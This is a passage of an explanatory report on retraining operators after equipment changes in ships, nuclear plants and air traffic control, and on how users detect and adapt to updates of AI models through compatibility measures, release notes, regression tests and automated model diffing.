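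The Navy also surveyed its crews about the controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that crews most often asked for physical throttles, which the Navy planned to begin installing in summer 2020. Its engineers also wanted basic information, such as the ship's heading, to appear in the same place on every screen. The Comprehensive Review had warned that sailors could not expect familiar equipment even on another ship of the same class.

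When the Navy upgrades a ship's bridge, the crew has to learn the new version. Sullivan (2023), in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, describes sailors from the USS Fitzgerald practising on the new version of the steering and propulsion controls in a Philadelphia laboratory in May 2023, while instructors explained how it differed from the one on their ship. This was effectively differences training. However, the Navy was not due to install the system until the following year, so the sailors would have needed a refresher.

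In 2025 the crew of the USS Delbert D. Black trained before their ship received new steering software. Ell (2025), in *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*, says the crew used a mock-up of a destroyer's bridge that can simulate faults. This was much better training than the McCain's crew received. Both articles are Navy publicity, and they describe practice and feedback from sailors but no test at the end.

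### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor operator for a particular plant. Its rules require operators to retrain whether or not anything has changed, in back-to-back requalification programmes of up to two years each. Operators take a comprehensive written exam in each programme and an operating test every year. The plant's owner normally prepares and gives these tests, but NRC inspectors review them and the agency can set its own.

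The rules' standard programme includes changes to the plant's design and procedures. Owners can instead build their training from an analysis of the operators' tasks, as US power plants generally do. Operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short need at least 40 hours under supervision before they can return to normal duty. (A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so some of these details may change.)

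Operators do much of their practice in a simulator that reproduces their plant's control room. The NRC requires the owner to keep testing the simulator and to correct discrepancies. Under ANSI/ANS-3.5, the industry standard for these simulators, an owner generally has up to 24 months to copy a relevant change from the plant to the simulator, or less if the operators' training needs call for it. Without the shorter limit, operators could spend up to two years practising a response that no longer works in the plant.

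A plant with only one simulator also has to decide when to convert it before a large change. If it converts the simulator early, operators can practise on the new controls but can no longer rehearse emergencies on the controls they still use at work. If it waits too long, they start using the new controls with little practice. Converting the simulator shortly before the changeover seems the best compromise, provided every crew can get enough time in it.

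Nuclear plant owners often modernise a control room in steps, because they can do much of the work only when the reactor is shut down. Each step changes less than a complete replacement would, but operators have to relearn parts of the room every time. If a plant replaces its controls during four shutdowns 18 months apart, the work takes 54 months from the first shutdown to the last, and operators have to learn three temporary control rooms before the final one.

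The NRC's guidance for reviewing such projects, NUREG-0711, treats training as one of 12 parts of the human-factors work. The others include analysing the operators' tasks, testing the design with crews in a simulator, and monitoring how people perform after installation. It also calls for attention to the temporary arrangements between steps. These matter because old and new controls that work well separately may confuse operators when they are side by side. The guidance does not bind owners as a regulation would.

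### Air traffic controllers

A European air traffic controller's licence is valid only for particular units and positions, so controllers who move to another unit must train there. EU Regulation 2015/340 also provides for conversion training when the unit itself changes, such as when it gets a new radar display, a redrawn block of airspace or a different procedure.

The air traffic service provider first assesses the safety of the change. If the assessment finds that controllers need training, a training organisation develops a course, which the national authority must approve. The training organisation must specify the course's length, its teaching method and how controllers will be examined or assessed. Controllers must complete the course before they work in the changed environment. The rule does not specify when they need a simulator, so two providers could reasonably train their controllers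 differently for the same new display.

How controllers are retrained depends on the provider's first assessment of the change. Suppose a provider adjusts the software that predicts conflicts between aircraft so that it warns controllers two minutes ahead instead of three. The display looks the same, so the provider might decide a written notice is enough. But controllers who had learned to finish another task before dealing with a warning would have a minute less than they expected.

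### Compared with aviation's levels

Under the FAA's levels, someone outside the airline must judge each difference and set a minimum for both training and checking. Shipping has no equivalent. European controllers get a course suited to the change, but without a common scale, an outsider can't tell whether one provider requires much less training than another.

Nuclear operators are tested more regularly, but a general test may not include the part of the plant that has changed. If an owner has 40 simulator scenarios, one of which involves the changed equipment, and picks two at random for a crew's annual test, the crew has a 5% chance of getting the relevant one. By contrast, an FAA check at Level C or above would have to cover the difference.

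Aviation also tests pilots before retraining them, in its T1 and T2 tests. The NRC's guidance comes closest to this, but its tests are meant to show whether trained crews can run the new control room. These crews may no longer make the mistakes their old habits would have caused.

Under the European rule for controllers, the safety assessment determines whether they need training, so a provider that changes its conflict software has to consider the hazard and the training together, although it can still get both wrong. This is an advantage over how the FAA handled the MAX, where the staff who set the training level did not know about the redesign of MCAS.

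Nuclear regulation handles changes made in stages better than aviation regulation does. The FAA asks manufacturers to choose a base aircraft that reveals accumulated changes, whereas the NRC's guidance also considers the temporary arrangements people must work with between stages. The simulator must still match the plant after the project ends, so later changes should reach the operators' training even if nobody thought them important enough for a special course.

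## What happens when people keep working with an AI that has been updated?

People can get worse results with a more accurate AI than they got with its predecessor, because they still rely on their mental model of the old version. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), with the experiments that began this line of research.

### The assembly-line experiments

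The researchers built CAJA, a platform that imitates an assembly line. Cases arrive one after another, and a person decides each one with advice from an AI. CAJA leaves out the details of any real job, so people mainly have to learn when to trust the AI. The researchers designed it for workers from crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay.

The update came at round 75, after people had had a chance to learn where the AI tended to fail. Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), the team's own summary, reports that the joint performance of person and AI fell when the new version was more accurate but made errors in cases the old one had got right. When the new version was compatible with what people had learned, they benefited from its greater accuracy.

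So a better model can lower joint performance, but we can't tell from the experiments how often this happens in real work. Seventy-five rounds of an artificial task probably create a weaker habit than years on a hospital ward, so the effect could be larger there. But nurses and doctors may spot a wrong answer using their professional knowledge, whereas someone using CAJA has little to go on except the AI's record.

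### Counting new errors

Compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If *h*₁ is the old version and *h*₂ the new one,

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (cases both versions get right) / (cases *h*₁ gets right).

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 90, but the new one fails on 8 that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
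|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose an update raises an AI's score from 80 correct answers in 100 cases to 90. The new version is right in 72 of the 80 cases the old version got right, so its compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. It also corrects 18 of the old version's 20 errors. A doctor who has used the old version long enough to know which 20 cases it gets wrong accepts its answer in the other 80 and works out those 20 alone, correctly, so all 100 results are right. If the doctor keeps working this way after the update, 8 of the 80 accepted answers are wrong and the total falls to 92, even though the AI is more accurate. The 18 corrected answers make no difference, because the doctor was already handling those cases without the AI.

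A colleague who accepts every answer has the opposite experience, and goes from 80 right to 90. Most people are somewhere in between. Suppose a doctor checks a share *s* of the cases the old version gets wrong, always correctly, and accepts everything else. With the old version, 80 + 20*s* results are right. With the new version, the average is

72 + 20*s* + 18(1 − *s*) = 90 + 2*s*.

The update lowers the total if 80 + 20*s* is greater than 90 + 2*s*, or when *s* is above 10/18 (about 56%). In this example, the update helps people who rarely caught the old version's errors and hurts those who usually did, so an organisation that tested it on new recruits would see only the improvement.

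The measure is limited because it counts a misspelt name and a missed tumour equally. It also doesn't account for what people do with the answers. If the doctor double-checks all 8 of the newly wrong cases for some other reason, the new errors do no harm. Bansal and colleagues' function *m* marks the cases a person trusts the AI to get right. This suggests that an employer would find it more useful to count new errors in the cases that staff now accept without checking.

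Incompatibilities also accumulate over successive updates. If each of five updates is 90% compatible with the version before it, and the new errors fall independently, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the first version's correct answers remain correct in every later version. As with the FAA's choice of a base aircraft, an organisation should therefore measure compatibility against the version its staff trained on, which may be several versions old.

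### Training a model to avoid new errors

Bansal and colleagues tried ordinary training methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that they did not produce compatible updates. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training aims at overall accuracy, and a corrected error makes up for a new one. The researchers therefore changed the penalty that the new version receives for each mistake during training:

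penalty = (1 − λ) × *L* + λ × *D*.

Here *L* is the ordinary penalty. *D*, called dissonance, is the same penalty applied only to cases the old version got right. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much compatibility matters.

In a case the old version got right, *D* equals *L*, so the penalty is *L*. In a case it got wrong, *D* is zero and the penalty is only (1 − λ) × *L*. The method therefore gives less weight to cases the old version got wrong. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for leaving an old mistake uncorrected is half the penalty for making a new one, and at λ = 1 it is zero. Compatibility tends to reduce accuracy because these are the cases the new version most needs to learn from.

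Microsoft Research reports that, on data from the three tasks, developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but the loss grew as they sought more. It adds that more compatible updates reduce the effort of retraining users, and that when the loss of accuracy is too great, users need a good explanation of how the model has changed. Retraining the model and retraining the operator can therefore partly substitute for each other, though nobody has worked out how much of one replaces a given amount of the other.

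An update that is compatible on average may not be compatible for a particular user. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises the AI's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on face moles to 60%. The doctor may notice the drop and stop trusting a tool that is now much better at everything else, or may miss it and accept more wrong answers.

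Their solution is to give more weight, during training, to the kinds of cases a particular user deals with. They tested it on records of students answering questions, where the model had to predict whether a student would get an answer right, and scored each version on its combination of accuracy and compatibility. The personalised versions scored about 20% better on average, but a few people heavily influenced that average. Of ten students in one dataset, the score rose by more than 300% for one, while for three it was slightly worse than with the ordinary method. The median improvement was about 10%. Students whose records differed most from everyone else's tended to benefit most.

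The AI made predictions about the students, who did not work with it, so this tested the mathematics rather than how people behave. Personalisation would also complicate staff training, because if each doctor on a ward has a slightly different model, one doctor's warning about where the AI fails may be wrong for another doctor's model.

### Compatible language models

Right and wrong answers are harder to count for a language model, because many different answers can be useful. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), working with Apple, adapted the idea to language models. They use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips. In the example with 100 cases, it is 8/100, or 8%, while compatibility is 90%.

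They also count cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, because a user may have learned how to deal with the old mistake. If the correct answer is A, and the old model answered B but the new one answers C, neither accuracy nor compatibility has changed. Their wider measure includes such cases by counting every wrong answer from the new model that differs from the old model's answer. For summaries and other written answers, they compare each version's text with a reference text and record how often, and by how much, the new version is less similar to it. This is a rough guide, since a summary can be less similar to the reference just because it uses different words, which readers wouldn't mind.

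The researchers studied models that a developer has adapted to a particular task by training a small add-on, called an adapter. When the underlying model changes, the developer has to train the adapter again. The researchers found negative flips across a range of tasks and models, even when the training procedure stayed the same. To reduce these flips, they trained a compatibility adapter, which learns from both the old and new versions. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, training moves the adapter's predictions towards the new version's if the adapter already predicts the correct token, and towards the old version's if it doesn't.

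The method's best reported result was 40% fewer negative flips when a language-understanding model moved from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. If it worked equally well in the example with 100 cases, about 5 of the 8 new errors would remain, and users would still have to learn about those. The method also requires access to both versions and the ability to train part of the new one. A company that runs its own copy of a model can do this, but a customer of a hosted chatbot normally cannot.

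### Do people notice an update?

In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023; conference version 2025), Mohanty, Lim and Luther used two real generations of a Microsoft face-recognition model, released in 2017 and 2021. They asked people recruited online to find matches for eight historical photographs each. For each photograph, the software picked one of the two models at random, and nobody told the participants which it was or whether it had changed.

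Participants had trouble noticing when the model changed, even though the old one tended to return many more candidates, most of them wrong. The model still affected how they worked and how well they did. In a second study, ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs, kept diaries for two weeks. They knew there were two models and could switch between them. They came up with differing theories about the models, so in workplaces where people learn about updates from each other, a colleague's confident explanation may be a guess.

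The first study comes closer to an unannounced update, but its participants saw only eight photographs and the model could change at any of them, so they had little time to get used to either version. The diary keepers had time to get used to their system, but there were only ten of them and they knew about the change. A long-standing user who gets no notice might do better than the first group, having learned what to expect, or might do worse, having stopped checking the AI's output.

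Small changes are even harder to spot. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments* tracks how chatbots rate presidential actions and proposed reforms from day to day.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a study in which researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 score hypothetical reforms and also asked it each day when its training data ended. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered the end of August. On those days its comments were also 16% longer on average, and it gave the reforms lower scores (3.41 against 3.67). The researchers infer that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. Nobody has confirmed this, and a model's statements about itself are unreliable, but the changes in comment length and scores support the inference. The researchers found these changes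 by averaging many answers. A user who saw only one answer would have had almost no chance of noticing, and the researchers think the only way would have been to ask the model about itself.

People also report declines that have not happened. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers kept only votes on models whose versions were fixed, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

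The same voters became harsher, by 1.90 points a month among some 24,500 whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, so the arrival of fussier people could explain only part of the rise. The researchers identified voters by network address, so a few of these "voters" may be several people. Harder questions can't be ruled out as a partial cause, because the public data includes labels for each question's difficulty but not its text. The researchers think better models elsewhere raised people's standards.

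In 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of votes that picked a winner, so people's standards had changed without affecting how they compared the models. To find out whether an update made its AI worse, an organisation should therefore show people old and new answers side by side, without labels, instead of counting complaints. If it can only collect ratings, it can keep an unchanged model in the test as a reference. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged pairs to correct for the general drift, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

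### Telling people and showing them

Telling people that they have a new model may at least make them start experimenting again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines chat logs from people who moved from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to its successor, GPT-4. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they had settled into a consistent way of phrasing requests. After the move, their phrasing varied about as much as a typical beginner's. However, they had chosen the new model and knew its name, and people who choose to switch may be more inclined to experiment than those whose employer changes the model for them.

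People who experiment with the new version may still misjudge it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how well people could tell whether an update had helped. The 280 participants watched a simple program move around a grid, where it gained or lost points for collecting coloured balls and lost points for entering lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the program's moves, and the researchers then offered a replacement that agreed better with the corrections.

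| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message that the program had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions on a board picked at random |
| Contrasting board | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

Everyone who saw a demonstration could accept or reject the new version. Some updates were harmful, meaning the new version scored worse on average across 18 boards. People who had seen the contrasting board rejected 72.7% of the harmful updates. People who had seen the same board rejected only 42.0%, even though the researchers had warned everyone that an update could make the program worse.

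When an update was helpful, the same-board group was better at the narrower task of picking the version that did better on that particular board (89.8% against 77.7%). They had learned whether their corrections had worked there, but not what else had changed. Similarly, a customer who reports a fault and then tests only whether the supplier has fixed it doesn't learn what else is different. For the 737 MAX, the contrasting demonstration would have been a flight with a failed sensor.

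The groups rated their demonstrations about equally satisfying, so a survey after training would not have shown which was better. Designing a contrasting demonstration is also harder outside a game. The researchers could use a scoring rule to calculate where the two versions differed most. A hospital would have to find such cases, and someone would have to know the right answer for each one.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a notice alone helps. The notice-only group ended up with worse programs than the contrasting-board group (average scores of 8.11 and 9.77), but part of that gap may have arisen because the notice-only group got each new version automatically and could not refuse a bad one. Participants were also not professionals, and they judged each version straight after seeing it, without years of habit. The results are good evidence for choosing demonstrations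 carefully, but weaker evidence about what an experienced operator does a month later.

### How slowly beliefs change

The best recent evidence on how quickly people revise their trust in an AI comes from an experiment in which the AI was not updated. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks but stayed fixed within each. After every answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future.

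The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal reasoner. Suppose someone starts with a belief *p* and holds it as firmly as if it came from *S* earlier cases. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the ideal belief is

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

With *p* at 80% and *S* at 10, a single wrong answer should lower the belief to 8/11, or about 73%. Participants adjusted in the right direction but only about half as far on average, which would leave them at about 76% here. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with 10 points more trust in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more, even though the AI's accuracy on that task was different. An update that improves an assistant's grammar could therefore also raise people's trust in its travel plans.

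"Half as far" may give the wrong picture of how individuals behave. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalyzed the same data and found that people left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. When they did change it, they moved it nearly as far as the ideal reasoner. An operator might therefore hold an old belief through several surprises and then revise it sharply. However, the researchers caution that an unchanged estimate doesn't prove an unchanged belief, since people may round their answers or not bother to move a slider for a small change.

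Operators can be reasonable in revising their estimate of an AI's accuracy slowly. Suppose an operator has seen an AI handle 200 cases of one kind with 80% accuracy, and an unannounced update makes it fail on every case of that kind. After ten failures in a row, even the ideal reasoner would put its accuracy at 160/210, or 76%, because the formula treats all the evidence as coming from the same system. If the operator knows about the update and counts the old experience as only 10 cases, the same ten failures would lower the estimate to 8/20, or 40%. So a notice can be useful even if it doesn't explain what has changed, because it gives people a reason to rely less on their past experience.

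Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study also learned after every case whether the AI had been right. Operators often don't get this feedback, and someone who accepts an answer without checking it may never find out whether it was right. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) says that joint performance eventually returns to its earlier level as users revise their mental models, but that update opacity may delay this. The recovery also depends on feedback, which is scarcest in the cases people have stopped checking.

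### Should a better model wait for its users?

Compatibility protects habits that people learned from a worse model, but it leaves someone worse off. Suppose a developer can release either the full update from the earlier example or a compatible one that gets 88 of 100 cases right and makes only 3 new errors. The numbers below are correct results per 100 cases, assuming people are always right when they check.

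| User | Full update | Compatible update |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, still checks only the 20 cases the old version got wrong | 92 | 97 |
| New, accepts every answer | 90 | 88 |
| Retrained, checks every case the new version gets wrong | 100, with 10 checks | 100, with 12 checks |

The compatible version is better for experienced staff until they retrain, but worse for everyone else, including new staff, who have no habits from the old version. A hospital with a stable team and serious consequences for errors has a good reason to choose it for a while, while a company where half the staff leave each year has much less reason.

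Part of the objection is mistaken, because the original measure gives a new version credit for keeping the old one's correct answers but not for repeating its mistakes. The objection applies better to Echterhoff and colleagues' wider measure, under which a new model that gets an answer wrong should preferably make the same error as the old one. Repeating an error helps people who can recognise it, but those who have been accepting it might more easily notice a new and stranger one.

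The reply that compatibility gives the organisation time for training is reasonable, provided the training happens. Staff would at first have 3 new errors to learn about instead of 8, and the organisation could prepare them for the full update before switching to it. But staff would then have to learn two new versions instead of one, and the second might make errors that the first had avoided. If the two releases come close together, a single change with proper training may be easier.

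An organisation that delays the full update without training its staff may be less prepared for it than it was at the start. Each month that the AI remains right in the cases staff no longer check probably makes them less likely to check.

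## How can users find out what has changed in an AI model?

Users can read what the supplier publishes about a new version, but they usually have to test it against the old one to learn how it will affect their own work. In aviation, differences training starts from a list of differences that the aircraft manufacturer writes and the FAA reviews. A hospital or bank that uses an AI model has to put most of that list together itself, and can't expect to find everything.

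### Update opacity

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* for cases where an expert who inspects a model can't tell why the current version answers the same input differently from the previous one. For example, a doctor might see two patients with the same symptoms and history a month apart and get different diagnoses from the same tool because it was updated in between, and the newer answer isn't necessarily better.

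The usual explanation tools don't remove update opacity, because they explain one version of a model at a time and update opacity concerns the relation between two. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of a scan that most influenced the model's answer, but only for the version in use. Hatherley suggests developing explanations that compare versions directly, but warns that these would only approximate the change in the model's reasoning and could make users overconfident.

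Operators who are retraining often need to know what changed more than why. A nurse who knows that a pump's dose unit is now millilitres can work safely without knowing the manufacturer's reasons. In untested cases, the reasons help people guess where else the behaviour might have changed.

Copies of a model can also differ between places. If two hospitals each retrain a diagnostic tool on their own patients' data, a doctor who works at both is much like a pilot who flies more than one kind of aircraft, except that the two tools have the same name and interface.

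In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) treat this as a problem of access to information. Sometimes the information doesn't exist because nobody logged the change. Sometimes it is in a technical file that a doctor has no time to open, or that the doctor reads but can't use because it describes data processing rather than patients. Telling everyone about every change would make the important ones hard to notice, so they propose a rule for choosing which changes to disclose among those too small to require a new regulatory assessment.

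The organisation first chooses measurements that describe the system working properly. If **m**(*t*₀) is the set of measurements at deployment and **m**(*t*ᵢ) the set after update *i*, users should hear about the update when

Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*t*ᵢ)) > ε.

Here Δ is the distance between the two sets, and ε is a threshold that depends on how people use the system. In the simplest case, Δ is the sum of the individual differences.

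The paper's example is a tool that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. The supplier retrains it after a software upgrade to the hospitals' scanners. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Suppose its accuracy rises from 90% to 91% and the share of patients over 75 whom it would transfer rises from 30% to 38%. The distance is 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, so a threshold of 0.05 triggers a notice. If the hospital had tracked only accuracy, the distance would be 0.01 and the doctors would not be notified. The rule therefore works only if someone has already chosen to measure what changes.

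As with compatibility, it makes more sense to measure changes from the version the doctors last trained on than from the one first deployed. Measuring from deployment catches small changes that add up, which measuring from the last update can miss. But once an update has crossed the threshold, later ones may keep triggering notices even if they change nothing more.

In the example, the doctors see a banner with the date of the update and the message "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." They can tap it for details. The notice is good because it identifies the patients affected and appears where doctors make the decision. It would be better if it also stated that transfers had become more frequent, since a busy doctor may not tap. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future work to test whether such notices change how people use a system.

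### What suppliers publish

Release notes are the easiest source to find and often the vaguest. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the entry for 10 February 2026 says that GPT-5.2 Instant will be "more measured and grounded in tone" and will more reliably put the most important information first. A manager can tell from this roughly what to look for, but not how often answers will differ or on which subjects.

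A supplier also can't announce a change it doesn't know it has made. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on problems at two of its settings, and unintentionally did the same at a third, Extended, which users choose when they want more thorough answers. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February and explained the mistake in its notes.

Migration guides are more specific, because suppliers write them for developers whose software might stop working. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for the move from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 warns that the new model reasons before answering unless the developer turns this off. The developer's limit on output length now has to cover both the reasoning and the answer, so a limit that used to be long enough may cut an answer short. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5 hands work to subagents (further copies of a model that do part of a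 job) more readily than its predecessors, and that wording left over from older prompts can make it check its work too much.

The guide describes real behaviour changes and is about the closest thing AI has to a manufacturer's difference table, but it doesn't grade the changes by the training they require. Its readers are programmers, so a claims handler who approves the model's letters will probably never see it unless a programmer passes on the relevant parts.

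OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* tells developers to change the model's name, keep the existing reasoning setting for the first attempt, and edit their prompts as little as possible. This advice is useful to anyone planning a test, because a team that changes all three at once won't know which one caused a difference.

From developers' safety reports, usually called system cards, users can learn whether a new model is more likely to do harm in the situations the developer tested, but not whether it still summarises a medical history correctly. Anthropic's report on Opus 5, for example, finds the model comparable to Opus 4.8 on child safety, bias, users' wellbeing and compliance with Anthropic's usage policy, but notes that its replies in longer conversations tend to be longer and more detailed than they should be. Developers also revise these reports, so an organisation that relies on one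 should note which edition it read. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic corrected a statement in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 about which puzzles from a reasoning test it had used in training.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

Suppliers used to publish much less. In July 2023, when people were complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) suggested that the lack of release notes might be the most important issue. He doubted that the model had got worse and thought people were noticing more of its flaws.

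*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. One was to decide whether a number was prime, or divisible only by 1 and itself. The June version did far worse on this task.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 numbers that weren't, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They took this to mean that neither version could do the task and that the update had only changed which answer the model guessed. They argued that the study had shown a change in the model's behaviour, but not a loss of capability. Suppliers often alter a model's behaviour cheaply through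 further training, while the model acquires its capabilities in an initial training run that is too expensive to repeat.

The researchers' revised study uses 500 primes and 500 other numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because their test was harder. They left out numbers with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts. The revised study drew from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of those have such a factor. The March version could spot many of them. For example, it rejected 16,450 because it is even. So the June version had become worse at easy cases, while both versions were guessing on hard ones.

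The revised study also supports the distinction between behaviour and capability. The researchers told both versions to think step by step. This instruction raised accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March but by 0.1 points in June. The average reply fell from 638 characters to four, as the model had largely stopped showing any working. These results don't prove the ability was still there, since the researchers didn't find another wording that brought it back.

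Operators would need retraining to stop giving a model work it has lost the ability to do, but if only its behaviour has changed, they may instead be able to learn to get the old results by asking differently. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that until someone works out how, the change affects operators in much the same way as a lost ability. For example, the June version tended to add text around its computer code. The study counted this as a failure even if the code itself was correct, but it would also have been a failure for a company whose software ran the model's replies directly.

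According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the researchers advised companies that depend on such models to monitor them similarly.

### Testing both versions on the organisation's own work

A regression test is a set of past cases that an organisation runs again after each update to find out whether the new version still gets them right. Suppliers can't do this as well because they don't have the cases. Anthropic has advised developers to test a new model before putting it into service.

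The main difficulty is that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 100 cases right. If the organisation runs the cases twice with no update in between, it should expect 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 answers to go from right to wrong, and another 9 to go from wrong to right. Someone who mistook the second run for a test of a new version would report nine new errors. Compatibility scores based on a single run are misleading in the same way.

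Running the old version twice shows how much variation is normal. Repeating each case several times also helps users detect changes. OpenAI has used a "4/4 reliability" test, in which a model passes a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. A model that is right 90% of the time on a question passes 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. If an update lowers its accuracy to 80%, its pass rate falls to 41%. A 10-point drop in accuracy therefore becomes a 25-point drop in the pass rate. This stricter test is also closer to what an operator means by a dependable answer.

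Rare errors are harder to catch. If a new fault affects one case in 100, a test with 300 randomly chosen cases has a 95% chance of including at least one. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is 26%. An organisation can improve the test by adding cases where a mistake would have serious consequences or where staff no longer check the answer.

For recent work, where nobody has yet established the right answers, the organisation can run both versions and have staff read only the cases where the versions disagree. If that happens in 5% of 2,000 cases, staff have 100 to read. In another of Chen, Zaharia and Zou's tests, which involved counting numbers with a certain property, the June version of GPT-4 gave a different final answer from the March version 67.6% of the time. Training could not make a difference that large manageable, so the sensible response would be to stop and find the cause.

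Both kinds of test require something from the old version, and suppliers withdraw old versions. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations switched automatically to a newer model. OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before removing o3 and 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5. An organisation should therefore save the old version's answers while that version is still available.

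### Letting one model look for differences in another

Regression tests can catch only the changes that somebody thought to test for. In the last two years, researchers have developed automated methods for finding unexpected changes, in which language models read most of the outputs.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that need only the models' answers, so a customer could use them on a hosted product. The researchers gave two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and the method grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group in one claim. The researchers then tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

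The comparison revealed differences that Google had not documented. The older version wrote in a more conversational, narrative way, while the newer one used more tables and mathematical notation. A direct count confirmed the change in formatting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. These changes aren't alarming, and a reader would notice a table, but software that expects plain paragraphs might fail.

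The researchers also compared an ordinary model with one from earlier work by some of the same team, which had learned in training to assume its user was a woman. The methods missed this assumption and reported other side effects of the training instead. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption. The researchers don't think the methods are ready to be used on their own as safety audits.

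Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, put more effort into avoiding false alarms. Their method groups prompts by subject and has both versions answer them. One language model reads a sample from each group and describes a possible difference in plain words. Another then scores how well that description fits each of a set of new answers, without being told which version wrote them. The method reports a difference only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

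To test the method, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt a particular trait, and repeated this four times for each of 36 traits. In all 144 runs, the method produced at least one description that matched the planted trait. This is encouraging, but a trait that a model is instructed to display is probably easier to detect than the effects of an ordinary update.

They also tested real modifications, including a version of Meta's Llama 3 in which they edited ten facts, one of them about the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model tended to drift into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, and sometimes described entertainers as political figures. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. The developer of such an edit would have listed the ten changed facts, but users could not have predicted these side effects from that list.

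The method is cheap, at about 9 cents per proposed difference, or roughly $18 for the 200 the researchers generated in each comparison. But its findings depend on the prompts. A model altered to forget Harry Potter seemed unchanged on prompts about personality, but gave vaguer and less accurate answers when completing statements about people and things. The researchers also warn that the method can miss rare failures.

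*BehaviorBox* (2025) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each word of the same text, and labels the kinds of passage where one model does better. This requires access to the probabilities, which a supplier may not provide.

Automated comparison could also help with training. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, people judged updates best when they saw both versions in the situation where the results differed most. An organisation could use one of these methods to find such situations, and have an experienced staff member pick the ones that matter.

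### Why aircraft are easier to list

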